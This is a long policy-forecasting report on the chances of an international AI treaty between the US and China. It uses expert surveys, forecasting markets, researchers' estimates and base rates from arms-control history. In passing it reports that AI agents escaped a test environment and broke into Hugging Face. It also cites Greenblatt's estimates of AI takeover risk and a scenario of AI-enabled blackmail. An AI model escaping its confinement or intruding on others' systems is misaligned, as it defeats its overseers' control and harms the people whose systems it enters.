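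The survey closed before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over the summer, so the response to that incident is a first, weak test of the majority's view. Some governments moved closer together in the Finnish–Norwegian appeal and the Paris Call. But the G20 endorsed the Carolina Principles, and no government proposed treaty text with limits. Supporters of the accident theory can fairly reply that nobody died and that the respondents probably had something worse in mind.

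The CFR survey's 70% counts respondents who expected a slight improvement after an accident together with any who expected a treaty within months. The 2023 Metaculus workshop was small, but it is more informative on this point because its participants gave probabilities with and without a disaster.

### Who answered the CFR survey

CFR recruited respondents by emailing its individual and corporate members and the members of its Council of Councils, a network of foreign-policy institutes around the world. Brandt and Segal state that they wanted the expectations of experts rather than a representative sample of the public. Surveying experts is reasonable for this subject, but the respondents are not a representative sample of experts either.

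Of the roughly 230 respondents who answered optional questions about themselves, 84% lived in North America, 5% in Europe, and 3%, or about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific, a region that includes China, Japan and Australia. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence of how Chinese experts see the chances of a treaty. An American with decades of experience in Washington, who may have a good sense of what the Senate would ratify, can only infer what the Chinese government would accept.

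The respondents also skewed old. Of those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or over and only 1% were under 35. Answers about who will be able to build frontier AI differed by age. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected this ability to be concentrated in a few hands, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and only 32% of those aged 65 or over. Leaving out the oldest group would raise the overall share from 46% to about 57%, turning it from a minority into a majority. Brandt and Segal don't break down the governance answers by age, so it's unclear whether answers to the treaty question differ in a similar way.

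The survey was also voluntary, and those who replied may have been more interested in AI than the average CFR member. More than half of those who answered a question about their habits used AI chatbots daily at work. A third of all respondents then dropped out before the treaty question. If those who stayed cared most about AI policy, their answers might be more hopeful about a treaty than the whole group's, better informed, or both.

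### A second series across the Paris summit

The CFR survey took place only once, more than a year after the Paris summit, so it can't show whether the summit changed anyone's mind. The Atlantic Council's surveys are better for this purpose because they ask strategists and futurists every year what they expect of the coming decade. *Welcome to 2034* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey from November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025) reports the one from late November and early December 2024, after Trump's election and about ten weeks before the Paris summit. Its *Global Foresight 2036* reports the one from November and December 2025.

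Three of the repeated questions are relevant: which field will see the most growth in global cooperation (technology governance is one of the answers), how AI will affect global affairs, and whether China will try to take Taiwan by force. The table gives the available results.

| Survey | Respondents | Cooperation will grow most in technology governance | AI's effect will be positive | China will try to take Taiwan by force |
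|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | Over 160 | – | – | 70% |
| Nov 2023 | 288 | 14% | 51% | 50% |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | 357 | – | 58% | 65% |
| Nov–Dec 2025 | 447 | 20% | 56% | 70% |

The share of experts choosing technology governance rose from 14% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, but the whole increase could come from people giving up on climate cooperation. Respondents could choose only one field, and the share choosing climate change fell from 49% to 19%. Among those who did not choose climate change, technology governance got about 27% of the votes in 2023 (14% out of 51%) and about 25% in 2025 (20% out of 81%). Metaculus forecasts of a US–China treaty fell after Paris, and the survey may not show that experts became more hopeful about technology governance over the same period.

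The question is also only loosely related to a treaty. Technology governance can include cybersecurity or data as well as AI, and growth in cooperation could mean only more meetings. A respondent who expected no treaties at all could still choose technology governance as the field with the least bleak outlook.

Opinions about AI itself were nearly the same before and after the Paris summit. The share who expected a positive effect fell by two points, too little to mean much in groups of this size, and the share who expected a negative one rose from 29% to 32%. The positive share had changed more between the Bletchley and Paris summits, when it rose by seven points.

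The Taiwan question may be the most useful, because a war over Taiwan would almost certainly end talks on limiting AI. Here too, most of the change came before Paris. The share who expected an attempt to take the island rose by 15 points between November 2023 and late 2024, and by only five in the following year. The 2022 figure was as high as the latest one, so November 2023 looks like an unusually calm moment. This counts slightly against Paris as a turning point, since foreign-policy experts had already become more worried about China by the time of the summit. (The percentages are shares of people who agreed that China would try. A group in which everyone put the chance at 55% might produce a share close to 100%.)

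Respondents also had little faith in the UN, where Guterres wants governments to negotiate a framework on AI risks. In late 2025, 71% expected the UN to lose influence over the next decade and 6% expected it to gain influence. A year earlier, 75% had expected it to become less capable. The Atlantic Council changed the question's wording between the two surveys, so the four-point difference isn't evidence that views of the UN improved.

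All these answers seem to follow the news more closely than ten-year expectations should. The share of respondents who expected nobody to use a nuclear weapon in the coming decade rose from 52% to 78% within a year. The share who named public health as the leading field for cooperation fell from 25% at the end of 2022 to 14% a year later, as the pandemic receded. Different people answered each time, which explains part of the movement. A forecaster should not revise the estimated chance of a treaty by much because of one year's change in these surveys.

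### What each group can be expected to know

The CFR treaty question runs to 2035, and the earliest ten-year expectations from the Atlantic Council surveys run to the early 2030s, so nobody can check either yet. Until then, the best guide to the experts' accuracy is whether they know about the things that would decide the outcome.

Foreign-policy experts should be good at judging whether governments want an agreement, what they would demand in return and how a legislature might block it. They have less reason to know what inspectors would need to look for. In the CFR survey, 73% of respondents rated their knowledge of international relations or global governance at four or five out of five, but 39% gave themselves that rating for technical developments in AI. Specialists in governance or international law, who would know most about how treaties enter into force, made up 9% of those who gave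 a profession, or about 21 people.

Expertise in one part of foreign policy doesn't always carry over to another. In the latest Atlantic Council survey, 58% of respondents expected China to be the world's leading economic power by 2036. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, who work on international economics at the Atlantic Council, call this "very likely wrong" in the same publication. They calculate that China's economy would overtake America's only in 2041 if both kept growing as they did in 2025. Respondents who know a lot about NATO may likewise be guessing when the subject is how to verify AI training runs.

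AI specialists can judge how fast a limit on computation would become outdated, or whether a developer could hide a training run. Both questions matter for a treaty because governments won't rely on a limit they cannot check. Researchers in AI and computer science made up 17% of the CFR respondents who gave a profession, about 39 people. It would be interesting to compare their answers to the treaty question with the diplomats', though a good engineer may overestimate how much a workable technical solution would help overcome distrust between Washington and Beijing.

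Experienced forecasters have practice turning vague beliefs into numbers, learn how accurate they were, and are used to starting from base rates. But they have had few chances on the platforms to show how well they forecast AI treaties, and most have no access to the officials who would negotiate one. With few comparable events to draw on, a careful forecaster may rely on the same newspaper stories as everyone else.

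CFR's treaty question would be much more useful if all three groups answered it in percentages, and CFR could have used the 0-to-100 slider it had elsewhere in the survey. If the groups also separately estimated how likely the US and China were to join and how likely the treaty was to limit training, the result would be close to the probability of a strong regime.

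## Estimates that individual researchers have reasoned out

Even people who recommend a deal between the US and China to slow frontier AI don't expect to get one. The AI Futures Project, a US research group that published a detailed plan for such a deal in July 2026, puts the chance at 5–20%. In 2023 a researcher put it at 40%, but that estimate assumes alarm about AI has already taken hold in both countries, and it includes negotiations that might succeed too late to help. Unlike the median on a forecasting site, these estimates come with reasoning that readers can check step by step.

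### The CHARTS estimate

The 40% estimate is for an agreement called CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards). It would prohibit training runs likely to produce powerful AI with goals its developers did not intend. Nobody can measure that likelihood directly, so the rules would rely on proxies such as the size of a run. Inspectors, devices on the chips and new institutions would check compliance, and members would deny AI chips to countries that did not join.

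This is a strong regime except perhaps in its legal form, because the researcher saw at least a 40% chance that such an agreement would start out less formal than a treaty.

According to the researcher, governments would probably accept such limits only after a "risk awareness moment". This is the point at which a particular group, such as the people who shape policy in Washington or the Chinese public, becomes so worried about extreme risks from AI that measures politicians now consider unthinkable, or that cost a great deal, become "possible, though not inevitable". People in AI safety more often talk about a "warning shot", an event that frightens everyone at once, but a risk awareness moment can also follow a slow change of mind or an influential speech.

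The researcher was 90% confident that CHARTS would need such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and 60% confident that it would need one among the public too. One alarmed government might be enough, since it could win over the other with concessions on a different subject. But the researcher thought alarm would probably spread anyway, and gave a 70% chance that Chinese elites would follow within a year if American elites had such a moment.

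The full chain from today's politics to a working agreement has six steps, and the researcher put a probability on three of them.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Policy elites and the public in both countries become alarmed | None (assumed) |
| Campaigners push hard for the agreement | None (assumed) |
| The US and its allies agree informally on what they want from China | 60% |
| Serious negotiations with China begin | 70% |
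| The two sides sign before a catastrophe or a point of no return | None, but signing takes about four years |
| Within six months, the agreement is in force or countries mostly follow it | 70% |

The probabilities of the third and fourth steps multiply to 42%, which the researcher rounded to 40%. "Serious" negotiations are ones that would eventually succeed if no catastrophe came first, so the 40% doesn't account for the chance that alarm never develops or that a catastrophe comes before the negotiations succeed.

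The researcher arrived at the 60% and the 70% by introspection, after looking hard for data on how many proposed agreements states eventually make and finding none. Lowering both guesses by 15 points reduces their product to 25%, and raising both by 15 points increases it to 64%.

The chain also leaves out a direct deal between the US and China. The researcher gave about a 50% chance that the easiest route would begin with an informal agreement between the US and its allies, and a 30% chance that the easiest route would be purely bilateral. In September 2026 the US agreed with China on a dialogue and an incident channel, apparently without first settling a joint position with its allies. If a larger deal could happen the same way, 42% is too low for that reason alone.

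### How long an agreement would take

The researcher started from five groups of earlier agreements. Their best guess was that it would take four years to get from alarm to signature, with a 90% chance that it would take between two and eight.

| Comparison group | Weight | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
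| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer states | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Those of them that concern security and that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. The researcher shortened it mainly because frightened leaders would hurry, and lengthened it by smaller amounts because AI is harder to verify than nuclear weapons and states have made fewer agreements since the Cold War.

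The inspection agreements don't really belong in the table. Their 9.4 years run from the day a state joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the day its inspection agreement entered into force, which isn't the interval the researcher wanted. Without them, the average drops to 3.3 years. A second problem makes the average too low, because every group includes only agreements that states reached and leaves out talks that dragged on for a decade and failed.

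The researcher assumed roughly a lognormal distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of slow cases). With that distribution and a median of four years, the chance of signature is 5% within two years of the alarm, about 25% within three, and 95% within eight. If elites and the public in both countries become alarmed on 1 January 2027, the chance that the two countries sign before 2030 is 25% of 42%, or about 10%.

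Even 10% is too high, because it assumes that alarm takes hold in the White House by January, and by late November 2026 it had not. A forecaster who gives that a 50% chance would halve the estimate to 5%, the same probability that Metaculus forecasters gave in June to a US–China treaty limiting AGI before 2030. The match depends on the 50%, which is an invented figure, but it shows that a conditional estimate of 40% and an unconditional estimate of 5% can be consistent.

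Timing is a bigger problem for people who expect AI to advance quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, sees an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If alarm sets in at the start of 2027, the CHARTS figures give only a 2% chance that the two countries sign by the end of 2028. Signing by then would probably require fear to speed up diplomacy far more than the CHARTS researcher assumed.

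### The 2023 workshop and its stories of a halt

For the workshop that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held the same spring, the organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI improved and in whether laboratories and countries cooperated or competed. Experts then listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and the organisers turned the twenty or so most important into questions about government policies and agreements between laboratories. Teams of specialists, each with at least one professional forecaster, then estimated the probabilities.

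Two of the scenarios include an international limit on AI. In "Gatekeeper", a multinational non-profit controls the only superintelligence, and an agency like the IAEA prevents anyone from building a rival. In "The Pause Perdures", no system in 2030 is much more capable than GPT-4, because societies have decided to stop there.

The group working on the second scenario described how a pause might come about. In 2026, terrorists use an AI model to blackmail politicians in five countries with real and fabricated material. Several politicians kill themselves and another is assassinated. The scandal turns governments against further AI development, and the US starts to organise a treaty that bans training runs above roughly 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times the maximum in the MIRI draft. China resists at first, but joins because it must be a member to buy AI chips.

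In the CHARTS researcher's terms, a risk awareness moment in several countries leads to an agreement, and a side payment of chips brings in China. But China joins this easily in the story only because it is at least five years behind. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo estimated the American lead at about six months. A country that close behind would give up much more by stopping, so it would want much more than chips in return.

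The participants didn't think their more hopeful scenarios were likely. They gave a 16% chance of a treaty on mutual openness about large training runs by 2030, a 15% chance that the US would restrict computing capacity by 2027, and a 7% chance that it would enforce software on chips to track their use by 2028. They thought companies were more likely to act, giving a 50% chance that three of the largest laboratories would jointly commit to constraining development or deployment before 2027. Metaculus warned that these forecasts might not hold up well to further thought.

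### Two sets of plans with the same letters

More recent estimates start from plans for how governments and companies might handle dangerous AI. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, orders his plans by how much political will each needs and how much time it allows for safety work. The AI Futures Project uses almost the same letters for a different set of plans, so a probability for "Plan A" is ambiguous unless it is clear whose plan is meant.

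| Plan | Greenblatt | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation buys ten years | The US and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify |
| B | The US government secures one to three years | The US slows a little and also acts to slow China |
| C | The leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety | The US slows by a few months but stays ahead of China |
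| D | A small team inside a company works with little support | Companies race as fast as they can |
| E | Hardly anyone makes an effort | – |
| S | – | The US and China agree to shut frontier development down |

Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of an AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Each figure assumes that its plan is in effect and doesn't measure how likely that plan is. The gap between them also reflects more than the effect of a treaty. A world with enough political will for Plan A would probably also have more careful companies and better-funded safety research, which would lower the risk even if negotiations failed.

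The AI Futures Project's Plan A would delay superintelligence from about 2030, in the group's scenario, to 2040. Developers would publish everything that happens in the data centres where they train models, and inspectors from several countries would check what they publish. If the deal collapsed, either side could destroy the data centres built since it began, so that neither could race ahead with the extra chips. To make this possible, Kokotajlo suggests kill switches or, for people who distrust those, putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

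80,000 Hours reports the 5–20% as the probability the authors give to "Plan A (or something like it)" happening. In a Lawfare podcast episode recorded on 3 August 2026, the host said that Kokotajlo had raised his own figure from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Kokotajlo didn't correct him.

These figures have no deadline. But Plan A only makes sense before someone builds superintelligence, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expects AI to have begun improving itself by 2030, so his 18% mostly covers the next few years. It is more than three times the 5% from Metaculus. "Something like it" could include deals that no treaty question would count, which may explain part of the difference. However, the 18% excludes a shutdown under Plan S, which could also amount to a strong regime.

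The estimate also depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous. Kokotajlo's median date moved from 2027 to 2030 and back to 2028 in under two years. A later date gives diplomats more time to reach a deal, so his probability of one could change with his timeline, even without any news from Washington or Beijing.

### Does fear of AI lead to an agreement?

The CHARTS estimate, the workshop's blackmail story and the AI Futures Project's plan all assume that alarm makes a deal possible. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers AI, noted that the project's scenario begins with several shocks that convince the US government the situation is getting out of control, and doubted that this would happen.

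Kokotajlo's revised forecast after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that alarm does little to make a deal more likely. By the host's account, his probability for Plan D, an unrestrained race, fell from 30% to 20%, while Plan A gained only three points. The other seven points must have gone to other outcomes, such as the US slowing down alone or trying to hold China back. After an accident, a government can decide to act against AI and still not trust a rival, and it may even find harsh measures against that rival more attractive.

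The CHARTS researcher had allowed for this. Two governments that want a deal may still fail to agree on inspections, and people who learn how dangerous AI could be may also learn how useful it could be and accept the risk. Trump's remark in Shenzhen that superintelligence is good but "we have to watch it" sounds a lot like the second case.

In July 2026, a sceptical commenter on Astral Codex Ten said they would support some level of international agreement if AI pushed economic growth above 10% a year or unemployment above 20%, or if it caused security threats far worse than any so far. They would also support one if an AI agent escaped its confinement in defiance of its training and secretly copied itself, though they regarded that as fiction.

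The Hugging Face break-in that same month, which began when the agents escaped a test environment, meets part of the commenter's last condition. Even someone who sets a threshold in advance may therefore have to argue over whether events have crossed it. The economic thresholds have a worse drawback, which is that they could delay an agreement for too long. If an agreement takes four years after general alarm sets in, a government that waits for 20% unemployment will sign four years after unemployment reaches that level, when the AI systems that caused it will be long out of date.

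A treaty might avoid the wait if its limits did not apply at first. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposed this in spring 2025, just after the US and China had cut their tariffs on each other. The treaty would restrict development only when models came close to posing a global threat, and a network of national safety institutes, including China's, would judge when that was. Two governments that disagree about how soon the danger will arrive could both sign, because the sceptical one would expect to give up nothing.

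That is a good argument that the agreement would be easier to sign, and it weakens the claim that drastic limits need widespread alarm first. But the agreement would postpone the hardest decision. When an institute reports that an American model has come too close, the US government would have to stop a company that may be worth a trillion dollars, on the advice of a body that includes the country's main rival. The article gives no probability that governments would sign or that the US would then comply.

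Kokotajlo now thinks domestic rules should come before a US-China deal. He told Lawfare that his group may have been wrong to write a scenario in which nothing important happens until Washington and Beijing agree. He argued that Americans want regulation for reasons unrelated to China, and that Beijing is more likely to accept rules the US already follows. The usual objection in Washington is that the US cannot restrain itself until China promises to do the same, which he considers politically unrealistic. If he is right, early evidence of a treaty would appear in Congress before it appears at summits.

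### Do advocates overestimate their chances?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not claim that a deal is likely. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction" and as only "plausible enough to aim for". Kokotajlo also sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry it out. People who spend years designing an agreement may come to believe in it too much, but these statements suggest that the group is not exaggerating the plan's prospects.

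He does have a reputation as a forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) praises the "eerie accuracy" of his forecasts for 2021 to 2025. But those forecasts were about AI progress, and being very good at predicting what models will do may not make someone better than other people at predicting whether Xi Jinping will sign an agreement.

The sceptics' best political objection is about who would make the deal. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten compares such a deal to the opening to China in the 1970s, which only Richard Nixon could have achieved. A president would need firm support on the right and some respect on the left, and would have to finish within three or four years. The commenter calls the plan a work of fantasy, though hopefully a useful one. The objection has some force, though Trump might fit the description better than most presidents, at least in his support on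 the right. However, he has no wish to slow AI development.

Others dispute the need for a deal rather than its likelihood. Semafor reports that people who favour faster development dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Their view still matters to a forecast because they would lobby against any agreement.

Verification may be less of an obstacle than sceptics suppose. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that states could declare to each other, and that the first equipment for checking them would cost less than $10 billion. If these estimates are right, they would remove one reason the CHARTS researcher put the probability of serious negotiations with China no higher than 70%.

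Critics on the other side think the plan controls the wrong thing. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects someone to discover a training method so efficient that superintelligence no longer needs a large data centre, and wants governments to restrict the spread of research as well. Another pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing then knew the method, each could use it in secret. Kokotajlo replied that he was open to tougher limits on research if there were political will for them, but worried about what censorship would do to public debate on AI risk. The possibility of such a method makes an agreement between the two countries less likely to last, but no less likely to be signed.

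Advocates can't easily bypass the US and Chinese governments either. The CHARTS researcher thought an agreement led by other countries was unlikely to influence the two, because nobody could compel them to join and they would negotiate an agreement themselves if they saw a benefit. The Manifold market *Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty* is about a draft treaty that bans large training runs outside the remit of a new international body. The market resolves Yes if a single state ratifies the treaty by the end of 2030, even if the treaty never enters into force. Ratification by Barbados alone, for example, would meet that condition without restraining any frontier laboratory.

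### Do low estimates discourage effort?

If everyone who works on AI policy believes that a treaty has a 5% chance, few of them may work on one, which would make the chance harder to raise. This worry is reasonable because the 40% estimate in CHARTS assumes that at least ten people work mainly on bringing the agreement about and accept some loss of credibility with officials. The field had about 100 people in 2023.

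Yet the same researcher advised against a campaign at that stage, recommending that around eight people a year work on agreements, mostly on research and concrete proposals, and that 20 to 30 push only if an exceptional opportunity came up. Because the odds are long, Greenblatt also thinks most effort should go into his Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies, who can start without waiting for two presidents to act.

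A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement takes the opposite view. The commenter expects extinction if research continues as it has, and therefore wants people to prepare for the unlikely case in which political will suddenly appears. If that is the only case in which extinction can be avoided, it makes sense to plan for it despite the low odds. Preparing also takes fewer resources than campaigning, and a government that panicked after an accident would have little use for a treaty that experts still needed a year to draft.

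The value of a campaign depends on how much it would raise the probability of a treaty, so a campaign can be worthwhile even if a treaty is unlikely. Raising the chance from 3% to 6% does more good than raising it from 60% to 61%. To help people decide whether to campaign, a forecaster would have to estimate the probability both with a serious campaign and without one. The CHARTS researcher gave only the estimate with a campaign, 40%, so readers can't tell how much of that the campaigners would have contributed.

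## What earlier treaties suggest about the odds

If the US and China opened negotiations on a binding AI treaty in January 2027, the treaty would have about a 13% chance of being in force by the start of 2030 and a 38% chance by the start of 2035, judging by eight earlier attempts to restrict a technology. Neither government has proposed such negotiations, so the overall chances are lower. A strong regime would be harder still to achieve, since only one of the eight attempts let inspectors into the facilities of all the leading powers, and it took 17 years.

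### Eight attempts to restrict a technology

To build a base rate, a forecaster chooses comparable cases, counts how many succeeded and measures how long they took. The choice of cases matters most, and an easy mistake is to include only treaties that exist. The comparison groups behind the four-year estimate for CHARTS made this mistake. The table below therefore includes three attempts that have never come into force. It leaves out agreements between two countries.

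| Attempt | First proposed | Talks began | Signed | In force | Years from talks to force | Leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (atomic energy) | 1945 | June 1946 | – | – | Never | Soviet Union refused |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1954 | 1955 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | 8.4 | US, Soviet Union and UK joined; France and China refused |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | July 1965 | July 1968 | Mar 1970 | 4.6 | US, Soviet Union and UK joined; France and China waited until 1992 |
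| Biological Weapons Convention | 1966 | Feb 1971 | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 | 4.1 | US, Soviet Union and UK joined; China in 1984 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1966 | Mar 1980 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | 17.1 | US, Russia and China joined |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 1983 | Dec 1986 | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | 2.1 | US, Soviet Union and European Community joined; China in 1991 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1954 | Jan 1994 | Sept 1996 | – | Not yet | US and China signed but have not ratified |
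| Inspections for biological weapons | 1991 | Jan 1995 | – | – | Never | US rejected the draft in 2001 |

The Baruch Plan has the most in common with the MIRI draft. In June 1946 the US proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, send inspectors, and impose punishments that no country could veto. The US would give up its bombs only once the controls worked, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan that December. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

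When treaty talks began is often a matter of judgement. *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, counts more than eight years of negotiation before the 1963 test ban. But Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* says the US, the Soviet Union and Britain started their final meetings on 15 July and agreed on a text within ten days. The treaty took effect on 10 October, a date also given by the National Archives in Washington, so it took 8.4 years counted from the start of negotiations or 87 days counted from the start of the final meetings.

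The biological weapons talks had a similar problem. According to Tuzmukhamedov's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, governments submitted proposals to the UN in 1966 but stalled because they were also trying to ban chemical weapons. They separated the two issues in 1971, and on 5 August that year the Soviet bloc and the US submitted identical drafts.

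Ireland brought the spread of nuclear weapons before the UN as a separate question on 17 October 1958, according to the United Nations' *Договор о нераспространении ядерного оружия, 1968 год* (2012), a procedural history in Russian. *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009) places the main negotiations between the end of July 1965 and April 1968. The treaty came into force on 5 March 1970, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

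The five treaties that came into force took a median of 4.6 years from the start of talks. Counting only the final test-ban meetings would lower the median to 4.1 years, and counting the biological weapons talks from 1966 would raise it to 8.3. The median from first proposal to entry into force is about nine and a half years. The CHARTS proposal dates from 2023, so an AI treaty that took as long would come into force in 2032 or 2033.

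### If talks began in 2027

If talks opened in January 2027 and the treaty took the median 4.6 years, it would come into force around August 2031. This date assumes success, so the next table gives the odds with failures included.

| Cases counted | In force within 3 years (by 2030) | In force within 8 years (by 2035) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five treaties in force | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4.6 years |
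| All eight attempts | 1 of 8 (13%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | Between 8.4 and 17.1 years |
| Two more failures added | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | At least 17.1 years |

Both additional failures come from Tuzmukhamedov's account. A world disarmament conference opened in 1932, produced no legal text and sat idle until it formally ended in 1937. In 1961 Washington and Moscow agreed on principles for general and complete disarmament, including the elimination of all weapons of mass destruction, and in May 1962 they submitted part of a joint draft treaty, but that effort also failed. These schemes were arguably far broader than a limit on one technology, so they are not in the main table. Historians write less about treaties that never happened, so a longer search could find more failures, and 38% is more likely too high than too low.

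Eight cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of all such attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from below 1% to 53% for one success in eight, and from 9% to 76% for three in eight. The table is enough to rule out near-certainty for 2030, but not to distinguish a 5% chance from a 20% one.

Signatures come sooner, and four of the eight attempts led to a signed treaty within three years of the start of talks: the Montreal Protocol, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and, by a month, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 12% chance that the US and China would sign an AI treaty by 2030. If talks have a 50% chance of producing a signed treaty within three years, 12% requires about a one-in-four chance that real negotiations open at the start of 2027. If they open later,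 even fewer of the earlier treaties were signed quickly enough to meet the deadline. The current dialogue between the two governments isn't a negotiation, so 12% looks high. The 5% forecast for a treaty limiting AGI requires a one-in-ten chance that negotiations open by then, which is easier to believe.

These odds are for treaties of all kinds, including some without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty left each side to monitor the other from outside its territory. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. Of the five treaties, only the Chemical Weapons Convention required the US, Russia and China to admit international inspectors, and it took by far the longest.

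A bilateral treaty gives more hope. The US and the Soviet Union began talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, broke them off for more than a year, and had a treaty in force by June 1988, six and a half years after they started. The treaty let each side's inspectors into the other's territory. If AI talks began around the end of 2026, a treaty on the same schedule would be in force by mid-2033. However, the missile treaty only required the two governments to count and destroy weapons they owned.

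### Autonomous weapons, 2013–2026

Governments are still arguing about a binding limit on AI in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed on the podcast Global Dispatches, traces the UN's discussions to a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. In 2014 states moved the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that already has rules against blinding lasers and incendiary weapons.

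Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. At their conference in December 2021, they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons because Russia, the US and others objected (News, *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots*, 2021). In 2023, a UN committee approved a resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 5, with China among the eight abstentions. Many countries could support the resolution because it expressed concern and asked for a report (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*).

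The next chance came at a conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate others. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations. The US had suggested a five-year timetable in October, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026).

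Delegates negotiated through the last night and settled for less early on Saturday morning. A group of government experts now has two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, describes the outcome as the latest failure to set guardrails for AI.

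Russia did the most to obstruct the talks. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, relaying The Guardian, cites diplomats who accused the Russian delegation of deliberately stalling and said the Americans were looking for a compromise. But removing Russia's veto would not have produced a treaty that the main military powers wanted. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the US and Israel also opposed the binding approach, which about 100 countries supported. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding text, RBC-Ukraine reports, while China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Germany's incoming government had promised in 2021 to work for a binding ban.

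An AI treaty between the United States and China would not need Russia's consent, so the US position is a better guide to its chances than Russia's veto. US delegates in Geneva mentioned that Trump and Xi had just discussed human control over autonomous weapons, but they still declined to accept a binding rule. If the United States won't write into law a principle that its president has endorsed, it is even less likely to accept a legal limit on technology that he wants to develop faster.

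In October 2025, Metaculus forecast a 5% chance that the US would sign a ban on these weapons before 2031. The Geneva outcome gives no reason to raise that forecast. The experts have until 2028 just to produce a text, and five years from the American suggestion would end in late 2031, after the question closes. On the same page, 17 forecasters gave a median date of April 2031 for a G20 country fielding fully autonomous lethal weapons. Human Rights Watch cites growing reports that militaries are already testing and deploying autonomous weapons, so a treaty would probably have to take weapons away from armies that already had them.

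Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, also drawing on The Guardian, notes that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years and that states banned cluster munitions through a separate process in 2008. CCW members did agree in 2003 on rules for clearing unexploded munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in Geneva that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, about as long as the cluster munitions text took.

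The US, Russia and China did not join those quick treaties. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was adopted in 2017 and entered into force in 2021, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution*, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. In 2021, diplomats raised the same problem of missing key countries as an objection to a separate ban on autonomous weapons. An AI treaty without the US and China could come into force just as quickly, but it would have the same weakness.

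### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a research paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argue that rapid progress may have to wait for a disaster. As they see it, the US has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept outside access to its models and training. They think better summits won't change these positions but a crisis might, because it forces leaders to decide quickly and weakens the people who usually block a decision. Most respondents to the CFR survey also expected a serious accident to bring countries closer together.

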